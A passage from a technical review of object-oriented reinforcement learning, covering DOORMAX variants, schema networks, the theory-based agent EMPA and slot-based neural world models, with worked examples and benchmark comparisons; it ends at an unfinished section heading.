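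Walsh, Szita and colleagues, including Diuk and Littman, supplied part of the answer in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012), which first appeared at a conference in 2009. In their version, each condition leads to a probability distribution over several effects, exactly one of which occurs at each step. The agent must learn the probabilities.

An agent can't learn the probability of each effect just by counting outcomes, because different effects can look the same. In a 5 by 5 maze, for example, the agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1, staying put if it hits a wall. Suppose it tries to go north with walls to its north and east. It moves west with probability 0.1 and stays put with probability 0.9. When it stays put, it can't tell whether it hit the north wall or slipped into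 the east one.

There it can learn only the sum p(north) + p(east) = 0.9. In a cell with a wall only to the east, it stays put 10% of the time, which gives p(east) = 0.1 and leaves 0.8 for p(north). Linear regression can estimate unknown numbers from noisy observations of their sums, and Walsh and colleagues developed a version for agents that learn as they go. It returns an estimate only when earlier data determine the answer precisely enough, and otherwise reports the outcome as unknown, so the agent can explore in the same optimistic way as DOORMAX. The number of "unknown" reports grows about in proportion to the number of possible effects, but much faster with the precision required, roughly as 1/ε⁴ for an error of at most ε.

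In the maze, this agent learned much faster than one that estimated a separate distribution for each set of distinguishable outcomes, but it had the considerable advantage of being given both the conditions and the list of possible effects. Walsh and colleagues explain that another algorithm could learn the conditions if they are short. Learning the possible effects is harder. Earlier work had shown that problem to be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Walsh and colleagues proposed a heuristic that starts with all conceivable effects and favours explanations in which few have a probability above zero, but they left testing it to future work. Diuk's doctoral dissertation includes algorithms with polynomial learning bounds for both deterministic and stochastic environments.

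### Which passenger, which box?

Class-level terms are ambiguous when an effect depends on a particular instance. With two passengers on the grid, on(taxi, passenger) can be true if the taxi is at either one, so it doesn't determine whose in-taxi attribute changes at pickup. Giving each passenger separate terms solves this but makes the string longer. If all passengers share a destination, one passenger requires seven terms and four require thirteen, and rules over seven-character strings don't apply to thirteen-character ones.

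Marom and Rosman (2018) address this in *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning* by describing the situation relative to one central object. In linguistics, "deictic" describes expressions such as "this" and "here", whose reference depends on who is speaking. For a passenger, the relevant facts might be whether the taxi is at *this* passenger's cell and whether *this* passenger is already aboard. The agent applies the same short rule to each passenger, however many there are.

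The same idea helps in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes around a grid. When the keeper pushes a box east, it moves unless something blocks its east side. The class-level term touchE(box, wall) can't capture this, because it may be true of a different box. The condition can instead be stated relative to the box being pushed, which moves if the keeper is to its west and nothing is to its east.

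Marom and Rosman adapted DOORMAX to these descriptions and proved that it still learns efficiently. They then tested zero-shot transfer, the use of learned rules in a changed environment without further training. The rules carried over to different numbers of passengers in Taxi and from one grid to a larger one in Sokoban. The transferred model predicts how objects move, but an agent still has to plan with it in each new puzzle. In the paper's published NeurIPS (2018) reviews, one reviewer called the Sokoban result impressive but objected that the paper did not show how well planning with the transferred model worked. In *Transferable dynamics models for efficient object-oriented reinforcement learning*, Marom and Rosman (2024) observe that much research on transfer is purely empirical.

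### What people supply

People must choose the classes, attributes, relations, types of effect and value of k before DOORMAX starts learning. Another NeurIPS reviewer thought this disqualified object-oriented MDPs from problems of real interest, because they need too much prior knowledge and do not fail gracefully when that knowledge is wrong. The reviewer described the deictic paper's practical advance as one "from small, idealized toy problems to bigger, idealized toy problems", but recommended accepting the paper for its theory.

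*Learning Propositional Functions for Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Hershkowitz, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2015) removes the hand-written relations from DOORMAX. For each pair of classes and each pair of attributes, it computes the smallest difference and the smallest ratio between the values, such as the distance from the taxi's column to the nearest wall's. It then trains a decision tree on these numbers to predict when each effect occurs.

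Three algorithms each ran for ten episodes on the classic Taxi map. Ordinary DOORMAX settled on a policy after about 260 actions, the version without relations after about 350, and Rmax with a plain table after about 4,500. Most of DOORMAX's advantage on this map therefore did not depend on an expert's list of relations. Comparing attributes by subtraction is still a strong hint in a grid world, where nearly everything depends on whether two things are next to each other.

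Hershkowitz and colleagues also checked whether the learned functions agreed with the human ones. They trained the functions on 10,000 random observations from maps between 5 and 30 cells on a side. The functions for walls to the north and south were almost perfect, which they attribute to the maps, whose only horizontal walls are at the top and bottom edges.

*RLang* (2022) instead adds more human knowledge, introducing a language in which people can write down part of an environment's rules. For Taxi, this partial description covered what happens when the taxi drives into a wall, picks up a passenger or drops one off. DOORMAX agents that started with it earned reward significantly sooner than agents without it.

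None of these versions learns the object classes. DOORMAX, for example, can learn how passengers behave, but it is given the passenger class. Diuk and colleagues hoped that later algorithms would learn the classes and let related ones inherit rules from a common parent. In Taxi the choice of classes is obvious, and so is the goal, which designers can state as a relation between the passenger and the destination. In Pitfall the classes depended on the colour heuristic. If that heuristic had labelled a log as a wall, the agent would have used what happened at the log to revise its rules about walls.

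## Schema networks and theory-based agents

DOORMAX cannot reliably learn a rule containing "or", such as that a crate moves east if a robot pushes it or if it sits on a moving belt. Kansky and colleagues' schema networks represent these alternatives as separate rules, each describing one sufficient cause. An effect occurs if at least one of its causes is present. Because the causes are separate, an agent can start from a future reward and work back to the actions that would bring it about.

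### Schemas and self-transitions

A schema network describes the world as a list of entities that all have the same binary attributes. Position becomes a set of binary variables, one for each cell. An entity's type is also an attribute, so a rule about bricks has "is a brick" among its preconditions.

A schema predicts that an attribute or a reward will have the value 1 at the next step if all its preconditions hold now. The preconditions can concern several entities and can include an action. Two formulas combine the probabilities:

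AND(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ = 1) × … × P(vₙ = 1)

OR(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − P(v₁ = 1)) × … × (1 − P(vₙ = 1))

AND gives the probability that a schema is active, and OR combines all the schemas that predict the same thing.

Take a crate and a robot on a single row of cells. One ungrounded schema, or template, is:

Φ(x, y) = AND(x is a crate in column c, y is a robot in column c − 1, the action is "east")

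The ungrounded schema predicts that x will be in column c + 1. Setting x = crate 1, y = robot 1, c = 4 and t = 6 gives a grounded schema, φ₁, which predicts that crate 1 will be in column 5 at time 7 if it is in column 4 at time 6, robot 1 is in column 3 and the action is "east". A second schema, φ₂, makes the same prediction if crate 1 is in column 4 on a moving belt.

These schemas only describe movement, so when neither is active, nothing yet predicts where the crate will be. A self-transition fills the gap by keeping the crate where it is:

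Λ = AND(not φ₁, not φ₂, crate 1 is in column 4)

Suppose the agent knows the crate's position and chooses "east", but the robot is in place with probability 0.8 and the belt is moving with probability 0.5. Then φ₁ is 0.8 and φ₂ is 0.5, so the crate moves to column 5 with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and stays in column 4 with probability 0.1. The probability of a whole next state is the product of such probabilities over every attribute of every entity.

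### Learning schemas from examples

To learn the schemas for one attribute, the agent collects examples. Each example x lists the attributes of an entity and its near neighbours at one step, together with the action, and y records whether the attribute was 1 at the next step. If w marks the preconditions of a schema with ones, then (1 − x)·w counts the preconditions that x fails to meet. The set of schemas W predicts 1 for x if that count is zero for at least one schema. Kansky and colleagues want the W that minimizes

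(1/D) Σ |y − f_W(x)| + C |W|

where D is the number of examples, f_W(x) is the prediction, |W| is the total number of preconditions and C is the price of each one. This problem is NP-hard, so they add schemas one at a time, using linear programs. For each new schema, they pick a positive example that no earlier schema explains. The new schema must fit it completely, and every negative example must fail at least one precondition. Within those limits, the program makes the other unexplained positive examples fail as few preconditions as possible. A second program then removes any precondition the schema can do without.

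Five observations of a crate show how this works:

| Example | Robot to the west | Action is "east" | Crate is red | On a moving belt | Crate moves east |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no | no |

A schema that fits example 1 cannot require a belt. It must require the action to exclude example 4 and the robot to exclude example 5. Requiring red would needlessly exclude example 2, so the schema is "robot to the west and action east". Example 3 is still unexplained, and only the belt precondition fits it while excluding examples 4 and 5. Also requiring red would fit these data equally well, but the second program removes that precondition.

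The method finds simple conditions that fit the examples, which are not necessarily the causes. Without example 5, the first schema would be "action is east" alone, and the model would predict that crates move even with no robot near them. The method also fails if identical examples have different outcomes, so Kansky and colleagues removed such contradictions from the data. In practice, they capped the number of schemas instead of tuning C.

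### Planning backward from a reward

To plan, the agent grounds its schemas for all entities at every step of a look-ahead window. A forward pass then finds the rewards that seem reachable. This pass is too optimistic. For example, if an entity can move to A or to B, the pass may mark a reward as reachable even though it requires the entity to be in both places at once.

The agent next takes the earliest positive reward on the list, fixes its value at 1 and searches backward for a consistent explanation. At least one schema that predicts the reward must be active, so all of that schema's preconditions must hold one step earlier. Each precondition then needs its own cause. The search ends when every chain of causes reaches an action or a fact about the current state. If two chains need different actions at the same step, the agent tries another cause, and if no combination works, it moves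 on to the next reward.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks and scores a point for each brick the ball breaks. The search starts from the point and works backward to the ball hitting the brick, then to the ball leaving the paddle, and finally to the moves that put the paddle under the ball.

With the positive reward still fixed, the agent tries to set as many negative rewards as possible to 0. It then acts and replans. The agent pursues the soonest reward it can reach without comparing total returns, so it can pass up a larger reward that comes slightly later.

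### Transfer to altered Breakout games

Kansky and colleagues tested zero-shot transfer on versions of Breakout with new layouts but the same movement rules. They compared schema networks with A3C, a model-free method that trains a neural network policy using many copies of the agent in parallel. A3C trained on 200,000 frames of standard Breakout, and schema networks on 100,000 frames of a smaller version. The reported scores are averages of the best two of five training runs for A3C and of all five runs for schema networks.

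The inputs also differed. One version of A3C received only the image, and the other also received 34 channels that marked the shape each pixel belonged to and the parts of the paddle. Schema networks received a list of entities, one for each pixel-sized part of an object, with 53 attributes that identified the part.

| Variation | Change | A3C, image only | A3C, image and entities | Schema networks |
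|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset Paddle | paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Middle Wall | a wall in mid-screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Random Target | one group of bricks, which reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Juggling | three balls and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

Schema networks scored 36.33 on standard Breakout, and raising the paddle or adding a wall lowered their score little or not at all. In Juggling, where a perfect player would score 0, they almost never dropped a ball. The extra channels helped A3C with Offset Paddle and Juggling but made no real difference in the other two games.

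The training frames and the choice of runs both favoured A3C, which makes the gap more convincing. But the schema network could plan afresh in each new layout, while A3C had to use a policy learned for the old one. The comparison did not include an agent that planned with a model without objects, which would have helped to separate the benefit of object rules from that of planning.

A further test compared the schema network with progressive networks, which extend A3C by adding a new network for each task, connected to the earlier ones. After 100,000 frames of ordinary Breakout and up to 45,000 more with the middle wall, the progressive networks were still adapting slowly. The schema network learned no new rules from the extra frames because it already had all the ones it needed.

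### Which bricks cause reward

Every brick in those games was worth a point, so a high score does not show that the model has learned what the reward depends on. Kansky and colleagues therefore trained both systems on a version in which bricks of six colours gave +1 and bricks of two colours gave −1. During training, the −1 bricks were placed at random, so position did not predict reward. In the test, all the +1 bricks were on one half of the wall and all the −1 bricks were on the other. An agent that had learned the effect of colour should aim for the half with the +1 bricks.

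Schema networks and A3C each trained for 200,000 frames. Schema networks averaged 5.77 points, A3C given entity information averaged 1.55, and A3C given only the image averaged −3.80. Kansky and colleagues conclude that schema networks learned which colours cause which rewards and that A3C showed no preference for either half.

This is weaker evidence than the layout tests. The standard deviations were 4.30 for schema networks and 6.41 for the better A3C agent, so the scores overlap considerably. The test requires aim as well as knowledge, so an agent that could tell the colours apart but not steer the ball would also score close to zero. A more direct check for the schema network is to read the preconditions of the schemas that predict reward.

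### Limits and an outside reimplementation

Kansky and colleagues list several simplifications: all states, actions and rewards were binary, the games were deterministic, and the agent always knew the exact state of every entity. Attributes such as bounciness could in principle be latent variables, but in the experiments the agent observed everything. Vicarious, their company, dismissed much deep reinforcement learning behaviour as stimulus-response mappings built on brittle cues. A3C's performance collapsed when the paddle was moved, which fits that description, but the schema network never had to find cues in an image.

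Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov (2020), in *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, wrote their own implementation of schema networks and changed it so that schemas predict only what appears or disappears. Their agent learned Breakout and, without retraining, scored about as well after they added a second ball, which supports the original claim about transfer. They did not repeat the other variations or the brick-colour test.

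They also ran into two problems. In some episodes the agent cleared part of the wall and then stopped making progress, because the next reward lay beyond its planning window and it had no reward to work back from. Some schemas also included an action that had no influence on the effect but had happened to coincide with it in training. Gorodetskiy and colleagues designed their planner to work around these schemas by first trying explanations that need no action.

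### Theories of a game

A schema learner starts with no knowledge of what can happen when two objects meet. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula et al., 2021) describes an agent with a great deal of this knowledge built in. The agent, EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent), builds a "theory" of each new game from predefined types of objects and events. Tsividis and colleagues modelled these types on the intuitive ideas about objects and agents that people have from early childhood, and call the approach theory-based reinforcement learning.

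EMPA writes its theories in part of the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which Tom Schaul designed for simple arcade games. A theory has three parts:

- Object classes, with a way of moving for each. Members of a class may stay still, move at random, fly in a straight line, or chase or avoid another class.
- Interaction rules for collisions between two classes. There are 14 possible effects, such as destroying an object, teleporting it or collecting it. A rule can depend on what the player's character, the avatar, is carrying.
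- Conditions for winning and losing. Each one says that the game ends when the number of objects in some class reaches zero.

With ten classes, this language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. EMPA compares theories by Bayesian inference:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) p(θ)

Here θ is a theory, and s and a are the states and actions so far. The prior p(θ) is the same for every theory, so the ranking depends only on how well each one predicts what the agent saw. For example, suppose a blue square moves one cell right three times in a row. If it is a missile flying right, the probability of this is 1. If it moves at random, with five equally likely options (four directions and staying put), the probability is (1/5)³ = 1/125. If these were the only two theories, EMPA would assign the missile theory a probability of over 99%.

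EMPA splits the probability of a theory into separate factors for free movement, collisions and the end of the game, so it doesn't have to list all 10³⁷ theories. It assumes collisions are deterministic and keeps only the best current rule for them. If a door blocks the avatar and later lets it through, EMPA looks for the smallest condition that explains the exception, such as the avatar holding a key.

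EMPA also has to learn what counts as winning. It expresses these conditions in terms of object types, for example "win if the number of blue objects is 0". When several conditions fit the evidence, EMPA keeps them all and tries to satisfy them together. Tsividis and colleagues note that it sometimes keeps looking for new ways to win when people would settle for the one they had found.

### Exploring untested collisions

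EMPA assumes that all members of a class behave alike and that a collision always has the same result, so it can learn most of what it needs to know about a pair of classes from one collision. It therefore tries to bring together every pair it has not yet seen in contact. Ten classes make only 45 pairs of different classes. The agent also tries to remove every object in a class to find out whether that ends the game.

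In Zelda, one of the test games, the avatar has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding dangerous creatures. EMPA first watches the creatures until it can predict their movements, then plans a route to one object of each type. When it picks up the key, it again treats the effect of touching each type of object as unknown, since the key might let the avatar walk through walls or protect it from the creatures. After a few hundred steps, it has learned that the key affects only the door. On the next level, it goes straight for the key and then the door, although the layout is new.

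EMPA plans forward by simulating actions in its most probable theory. Because winning states are rare, it also rewards partial progress. If the game ends when no diamonds are left, a state with one diamond fewer counts as a subgoal, and states score slightly higher when the avatar is closer to a diamond. EMPA finds what can remove a diamond by searching its rules for classes that destroy or collect diamonds. This is a short step of the backward reasoning that schema networks carry out in full.

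### Ninety games against people

Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 games, made up of 27 basic games and their variants. They recruited 300 people, each of whom played six games, so every game had 20 players. People and agents saw only coloured squares, with colours assigned at random to each person, so nothing looked like a key or a monster. The measure of learning efficiency was

(levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

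A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, and one who wins two of the five in the same number of steps scores 0.0008.

EMPA was more efficient than people on roughly two-thirds of the 90 games and less efficient on roughly a third. On 79 games, it was between a tenth and ten times as efficient as people. DDQN, a deep reinforcement learning agent, was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In Bait, a puzzle about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two and never solved the rest.

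Tsividis and colleagues explicitly do not treat DDQN as a rival account of human learning. People usually finished these games within 1,000 actions, when DDQN is still acting almost at random. Counting steps also leaves out computation time. EMPA could spend any amount of time on each move, up to 24 hours per game, whereas people had to play in real time.

### How much the hypothesis space explains

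EMPA's designers built in much of what it would otherwise have had to learn. The agent received a list of objects with their classes and positions, whereas DDQN had to learn from images. It also knew which object was the avatar, what type of avatar it was, and which objects were walls. Tsividis and colleagues say that EMPA could infer the avatar and the walls, but would need more computation to do so. The advantage EMPA gets from its language is harder to remove. All 90 games were VGDL games, so EMPA's hypothesis space closely matched the games it had to learn. EMPA's language cannot describe a lever that makes a door vanish on the far side of the room, because it only allows objects in contact to affect each other. Tsividis and colleagues write that it is an open question whether the approach would work in environments that fit the hypothesis space less well.

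EMPA's language was not enough by itself. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its exploration with occasional random actions, EMPA failed badly on games that need a long sequence of steps before anything informative happens. Without its planning aids, it could not win a single level of some games. Several of these weakened versions failed about as often as DDQN, even though they could still express the right theory. Tsividis and colleagues did not test the intact planner with a language that was too narrow or much too broad.

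In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) tested a later theory-based agent on ten VGDL games. The agent keeps 20 candidate theories and revises them one rule at a time. It solved all ten games within ten lives, while the median person solved nine. A version given the true rules from the start solved most games in its first life, which suggests that the learning agent spent most of its extra lives finding out the rules. A well-chosen language for expressing rules shortens this process. Because the theories are explicit, the agent can also use written advice as evidence. For example, "avoid yellow" raises the probability of theories in which yellow kills. When a player wrongly warned that a harmless green block was dangerous, the agent avoided green for three episodes.

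Two of the researchers who developed EMPA have since criticized it too. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) write in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* that researchers in practice design a separate hypothesis space by hand for each set of tasks, and that EMPA plans too slowly for complex domains. Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) add in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* that rules about pairs of colliding objects are hard to extend beyond simple Atari-style games. The agents in both papers instead write theories as general program code.

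*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a hand-built game language is unnecessary. It tested people, EMPA and eight large language models on twelve VGDL games. The language models reasoned in writing before acting. They received object colours and positions as text, with some general hints about grid games but no list of possible rules. People solved 75% of the levels, EMPA 64% and the best language model, DeepSeek V3.2, 65%. A year earlier, the language model in Colas's comparison had never solved more than one level of a game, but it was an older model that had not been trained to reason in writing first.

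Language models also have prior knowledge, and Botos and colleagues point out that nobody can control for what they absorbed from their training text. EMPA's assumptions, by contrast, are written down. After its first win on a level, EMPA also needed fewer steps than the language models to win again, with a median of 34 compared with between 45 and 88. The median for people was 32. Some of the smaller language models repeated their first winning route move for move, even after describing a shorter one.

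## Neural world models built from object slots

DOORMAX, schema networks and EMPA started with a list of objects supplied by people or another program, but an agent with a camera starts with pixels. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to divide an image into slots and predict how those slots change. Each slot is a vector that describes one object if training goes well. Most of the resulting world models represent objects but don't sort them into named types.

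### From pixels to slots

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the method that most of these models use. Slot attention turns an image into K slots in five steps:

1. An image-processing network converts the image into N feature vectors, x₁ to x_N. Each describes a small patch of the image, including where the patch is.
2. The method draws K starting slots at random from a single learned distribution.
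3. It compares every patch with every slot and divides each patch among the slots. The slot that matches best gets the largest share.
4. Each slot receives an average of the patches' features, weighted by its shares.
5. A small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's previous value. The same network updates every slot.

Locatello and colleagues ran steps 3 to 5 three times per image. Two formulas describe steps 3 and 4:

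A(n, k) = exp(m(n, k)) / Σ_j exp(m(n, j)), where m(n, k) = key(x_n) · query(s_k) / √D

u_k = Σ_n A(n, k) value(x_n) / Σ_n A(n, k)

A(n, k) is the share of patch n that goes to slot s_k, and u_k is the average that the slot receives. Key, query and value are learned linear maps, and D is the dimension of the vectors they produce.

The first formula is a softmax, which turns any set of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Attention usually takes the softmax over the inputs, so two slots could both end up representing the same crate, with neither representing the other crate. Slot attention takes it over the slots, so if slot 1 gets most of a patch, slot 2 gets little of it. *When Slots Compete* (2026) compares the process to k-means clustering, with the slots as cluster centres.

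Suppose an image has four patches, two from a red crate and two from a blue one. Each patch's feature is a single number, 2 for red and −2 for blue. For simplicity, this example omits the learned maps and sets each slot to its average. The two slots start at 0.5 and −0.5.

A red patch scores 2 × 0.5 = 1 with slot 1 and −1 with slot 2, so slot 1's share of it is e¹/(e¹ + e⁻¹) = 0.88. By the same calculation, slot 1 gets 0.12 of each blue patch. Its new value is (2 × 0.88 × 2 − 2 × 0.12 × 2)/2 = 1.52.

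| Round | Slots before | Slot 1's share of a red patch | Slots after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.88 | 1.52 and −1.52 |
| 2 | 1.52 and −1.52 | 0.998 | 1.99 and −1.99 |

After two rounds, slot 1 describes the red crate and slot 2 the blue one. If their starting values were swapped, the slots would describe the opposite crates. The slots start at random values because, if they started at the same value, every patch would split evenly between them and they would never separate.

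The network learns its features by rebuilding the image. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, which gives the slot's weight at each pixel. The masks add up to 1 at every pixel, and the rebuilt image is the weighted sum of the pictures. Training reduces the difference between this image and the original. It doesn't directly reward separating objects, so the network separates them only as far as that helps it rebuild the image.

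The grouping works very well in simple scenes. On computer-drawn images of up to six solid shapes, it scored 98.8 for agreement with the true objects, where 100 is a perfect match. A version that filled the slots with an ordinary network scored 60.4. For more realistic images, a later method, DINOSAUR, reconstructs the features of DINO, a large pretrained vision network, instead of the pixels. In video, many models start each frame's slots from the previous frame's slots, which encourages each slot to stay with the same object.

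### Predicting with shared functions

Once the image is a set of slots, the world model has to predict the next set. Ugadiarov, Vorobyov and Panov (2023), in *Relational Object-Centric Actor-Critic*, use a typical graph network. It computes the change in slot i as

Δs_i = node(s_i, a, Σ_{j≠i} edge(s_i, s_j, a))

where a is the action. The edge function computes a message to slot i from each other slot, and the node function combines the sum of the messages with the slot itself. Both are small neural networks, and the model uses the same two for every slot.

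For example, suppose a robot is in column 3, crates are in columns 4 and 8, and the action is "east". The edge function might return 1 if the sender is a robot just west of the receiver and 0 otherwise. The first crate then receives a total of 1, and the node function moves it to column 5. The second crate receives 0 and stays where it is. A trained network does the same computation, but its messages are long vectors that rarely have such a clear meaning.

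K slots exchange K(K − 1) messages, so 5 slots need 20 and 10 slots need 90. Zidan and colleagues list this quadratic growth among the main drawbacks of object-based models. Many recent models use a transformer instead of a graph network. A transformer also passes information between every pair of slots, but it computes a weight for each message, whereas the formula above adds them all equally.

The model must also work out which objects an action affects. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that predicting all the next slots from one action vector worked poorly, because that vector had to carry information about every object. Their agent, COMET, pairs the action with each slot and passes each pair through one shared network.

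### Templates without named types

Like schemas, the node and edge functions are templates whose variables are the slots i and j. Adding a fourth crate requires another slot but no new weights.

Yu and colleagues' model uses its marine function only for marines, whereas a slot model typically uses one function for crates, robots and walls. In the example, "east" moves the robot directly but moves a crate only if the robot pushes it. The node function can distinguish the two only by the numbers in their slots.

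The type "crate" is therefore at best a region in the space of possible slot vectors, rather than an explicit variable, and training need not give that region a sharp boundary. The vector also encodes colour, so the network may predict slightly different movements for a red crate and an otherwise identical blue one. A rule about the type "crate" would predict the same movement for both unless it mentioned colour.

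Any slot can hold any object, so a slot's number does not identify the object's type either. Locatello and colleagues deliberately avoided slots that specialize in one kind of object because they thought this could harm generalization. What a slot holds can also drift over time.

### Early models and the usual baseline

The Contrastive Structured World Model, or C-SWM (2020), combined slots with a graph network. It was trained to make its predicted next state similar to the real one and different from randomly chosen states, rather than to reconstruct images. Ugadiarov and colleagues note that nobody had used C-SWM to learn a policy. OP3 (2020) also learned to predict objects from images, but Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) point out in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* that it needed many episodes of random actions. SlotFormer (2023) used a transformer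 to predict slots far ahead in video.

Later work built complete agents and mostly compared them with DreamerV3. DreamerV3 also learns a world model, but it encodes the scene as a whole rather than object by object. It uses imagined sequences to train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the return. Another common baseline, TD-MPC2, also doesn't represent objects separately. It learns by predicting rewards and does not reconstruct images.

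### SOLD and the odd one out

*SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) trains its agent in imagination, as Dreamer does, but represents the scene with slots. The agent first learns slots from videos of random behaviour. A transformer then learns to predict future slots, and the actor and critic train on imagined sequences of 15 steps. The actor and critic process the slots with another transformer, which can also use information from earlier frames.

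The researchers designed eight tasks for a simulated robot arm. In three of them, the target is red, and in a fourth it is the object closest to red. In the other four, the target is the odd one out, so the agent has to compare colours. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD without slots | SOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the red object | 87.4 | 97.6 | 83.2 | 97.9 |
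| Reach the reddest object | 45.6 | 79.1 | 39.2 | 91.1 |
| Push the red block | 97.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| Pick up the red block | 96.7 | 87.6 | 22.9 | 85.8 |
| Reach the odd one out | 14.6 | 31.4 | 11.3 | 91.8 |
| Reach the only colour that appears once | 13.9 | 15.7 | 5.1 | 69.6 |
| Push the odd one out | 70.0 | 12.2 | 10.5 | 80.6 |
| Pick up the odd one out | 33.9 | 9.8 | 0.7 | 56.4 |

DreamerV3 was better than SOLD at pushing and picking up a red block. SOLD did much better on tasks that require comparing objects, especially the reaching tasks. The last row is weak evidence because the standard deviations were 36 points for DreamerV3 and 25 for SOLD.

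The version of SOLD without slots did very badly on the odd-one-out tasks, but this result exaggerates the value of slots. The same version also picked up the red block in only 22.9% of attempts, while DreamerV3, which has no slots, succeeded in 96.7%. The rest of SOLD seems to depend on slots, so removing them leaves an unusually poor agent.

### Guidance from a few labelled frames

Small objects have little effect on the training loss of a network that learns by rebuilding images. In the action game Hollow Knight, an unstructured agent called STORM rebuilt the background accurately but left out the player and the enemy. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with OC-STORM, which does not use slot attention. A person marks the important objects in about 6 to 12 frames.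 A pretrained video network, Cutie, then follows those objects through the game and produces one vector for each. The world model receives these vectors together with a small version of the whole image.

The main test covered 26 Atari games with 100,000 frames of training and five runs per game. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and human play is 100%.

| | STORM | OC-STORM |
|---|---|---|
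| Mean, all games | 114.2% | 134.8% |
| Median, all games | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| Mean, 13 games where the vision networks find all important objects | 147.7% | 186.2% |
| Mean, other 13 games | 80.8% | 83.4% |

OC-STORM scored higher than STORM in 18 games and lower in 7. One game, Krull, accounts for more than half of the rise in the mean, which helps explain why the median hardly moved. Adding the same object vectors to Zhang and colleagues' lightweight version of DreamerV3 raised its mean from 106.6% to 119.4%. The original DreamerV3 had reached a mean of 128.2% and a higher median than OC-STORM. DIAMOND, which doesn't use object vectors, reached a mean of 145.9%.

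In Hollow Knight, the researchers trained both agents against six bosses, with three runs each. OC-STORM won 48% of fights against Mage Lord, compared with 5% for STORM, and 100% against Hornet Protector, compared with 66.7%. It won less often than STORM against God Tamer (55% compared with 70%) but landed more hits. Neither agent beat Pure Vessel after the standard amount of training.

OC-STORM's labels also identify which objects matter. An agent without such labels has the harder problem of discovering this itself, so these results are better evidence about the value of good object information than about learning objects from scratch.

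### Changing the policy, the interactions and the search

Nishimoto and Matsubara changed how the policy uses slots. Their agent, STICA, learns slots during ordinary training, without labels or a separate pretraining stage. It keeps the fixed background out of the slots by storing it in a separate vector. A small network gives each slot a "causality score" between 0 and 1, which estimates whether the object matters for the decision. The policy and the critic multiply their attention to each slot by its score and rescale the results. If two slots would each get half the attention but have scores of 0.9 and 0.1, they end up with 90% and 10%.

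Vakhitov and colleagues, who use the same mechanism in COMET, describe these scores as learned relevance weights. The scores do not come from experiments that test cause and effect, and Nishimoto and Matsubara say they do not mean causality in the sense of causal inference.

In the eight Safety Gym tasks used to test STICA, a simulated robot sees the scene from its own viewpoint. Over three runs, STICA's mean return was 12.38 and DreamerV3's was 10.20. STICA's lead came entirely from the four tasks in which the robot must press the right button among several, where STICA averaged 9.1 and DreamerV3 4.3. On the four tasks in which the robot must reach a marked area, DreamerV3 was slightly ahead, at 16.1 to 15.7.

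Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, made interactions explicit. Their model, FIOC-WM, divides each object's description into a part that changes, d, such as position, and a part that stays constant, c, such as colour or mass. Leaving out random noise, it predicts

d_i(next) = f_self(d_i, c_i, a) + Σ_{j in N(i)} f_inter(d_i, d_j, c_j)

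N(i) is the set of objects interacting with object i at that moment. If nothing touches a crate, the second term is zero and only the self-transition applies, much as in a schema network. The graph network described earlier has no such set, so it has to learn to send messages with no effect between objects that aren't interacting.

The agent also plans in terms of interactions. To move a kettle to the stove, a high-level policy first selects contact between the arm and the kettle, then contact between the kettle and the stove. A low-level policy works out the movements. On Libero, a set of household robot tasks, the full agent succeeded 81% of the time. Treating all objects as always interacting lowered this to 63%, and removing the high-level policy lowered it to 58%. FIOC-WM's advantage therefore comes from its planning as well as its world model.

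*Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) presents ObjectZero, an agent that uses slots for tree search. Before each move, it simulates many possible sequences of actions, concentrating on the promising ones. ObjectZero reuses the code and nearly all the settings of EfficientZeroV2, which searches in the same way without objects, so comparing the two is one of the fairest comparisons available.

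The ObjectZero experiments used two robot tasks, touching a target cube and lifting a block, with three runs each. ObjectZero learned the first task faster than DreamerV3 and did slightly better on the second, but it was about level with EfficientZeroV2 on both. COMET, the later agent from the same group, had a higher average score across eight tasks than the object-based and unstructured agents it was compared with, but Vakhitov and colleagues claim this only for early in training.

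### How much comes from perception

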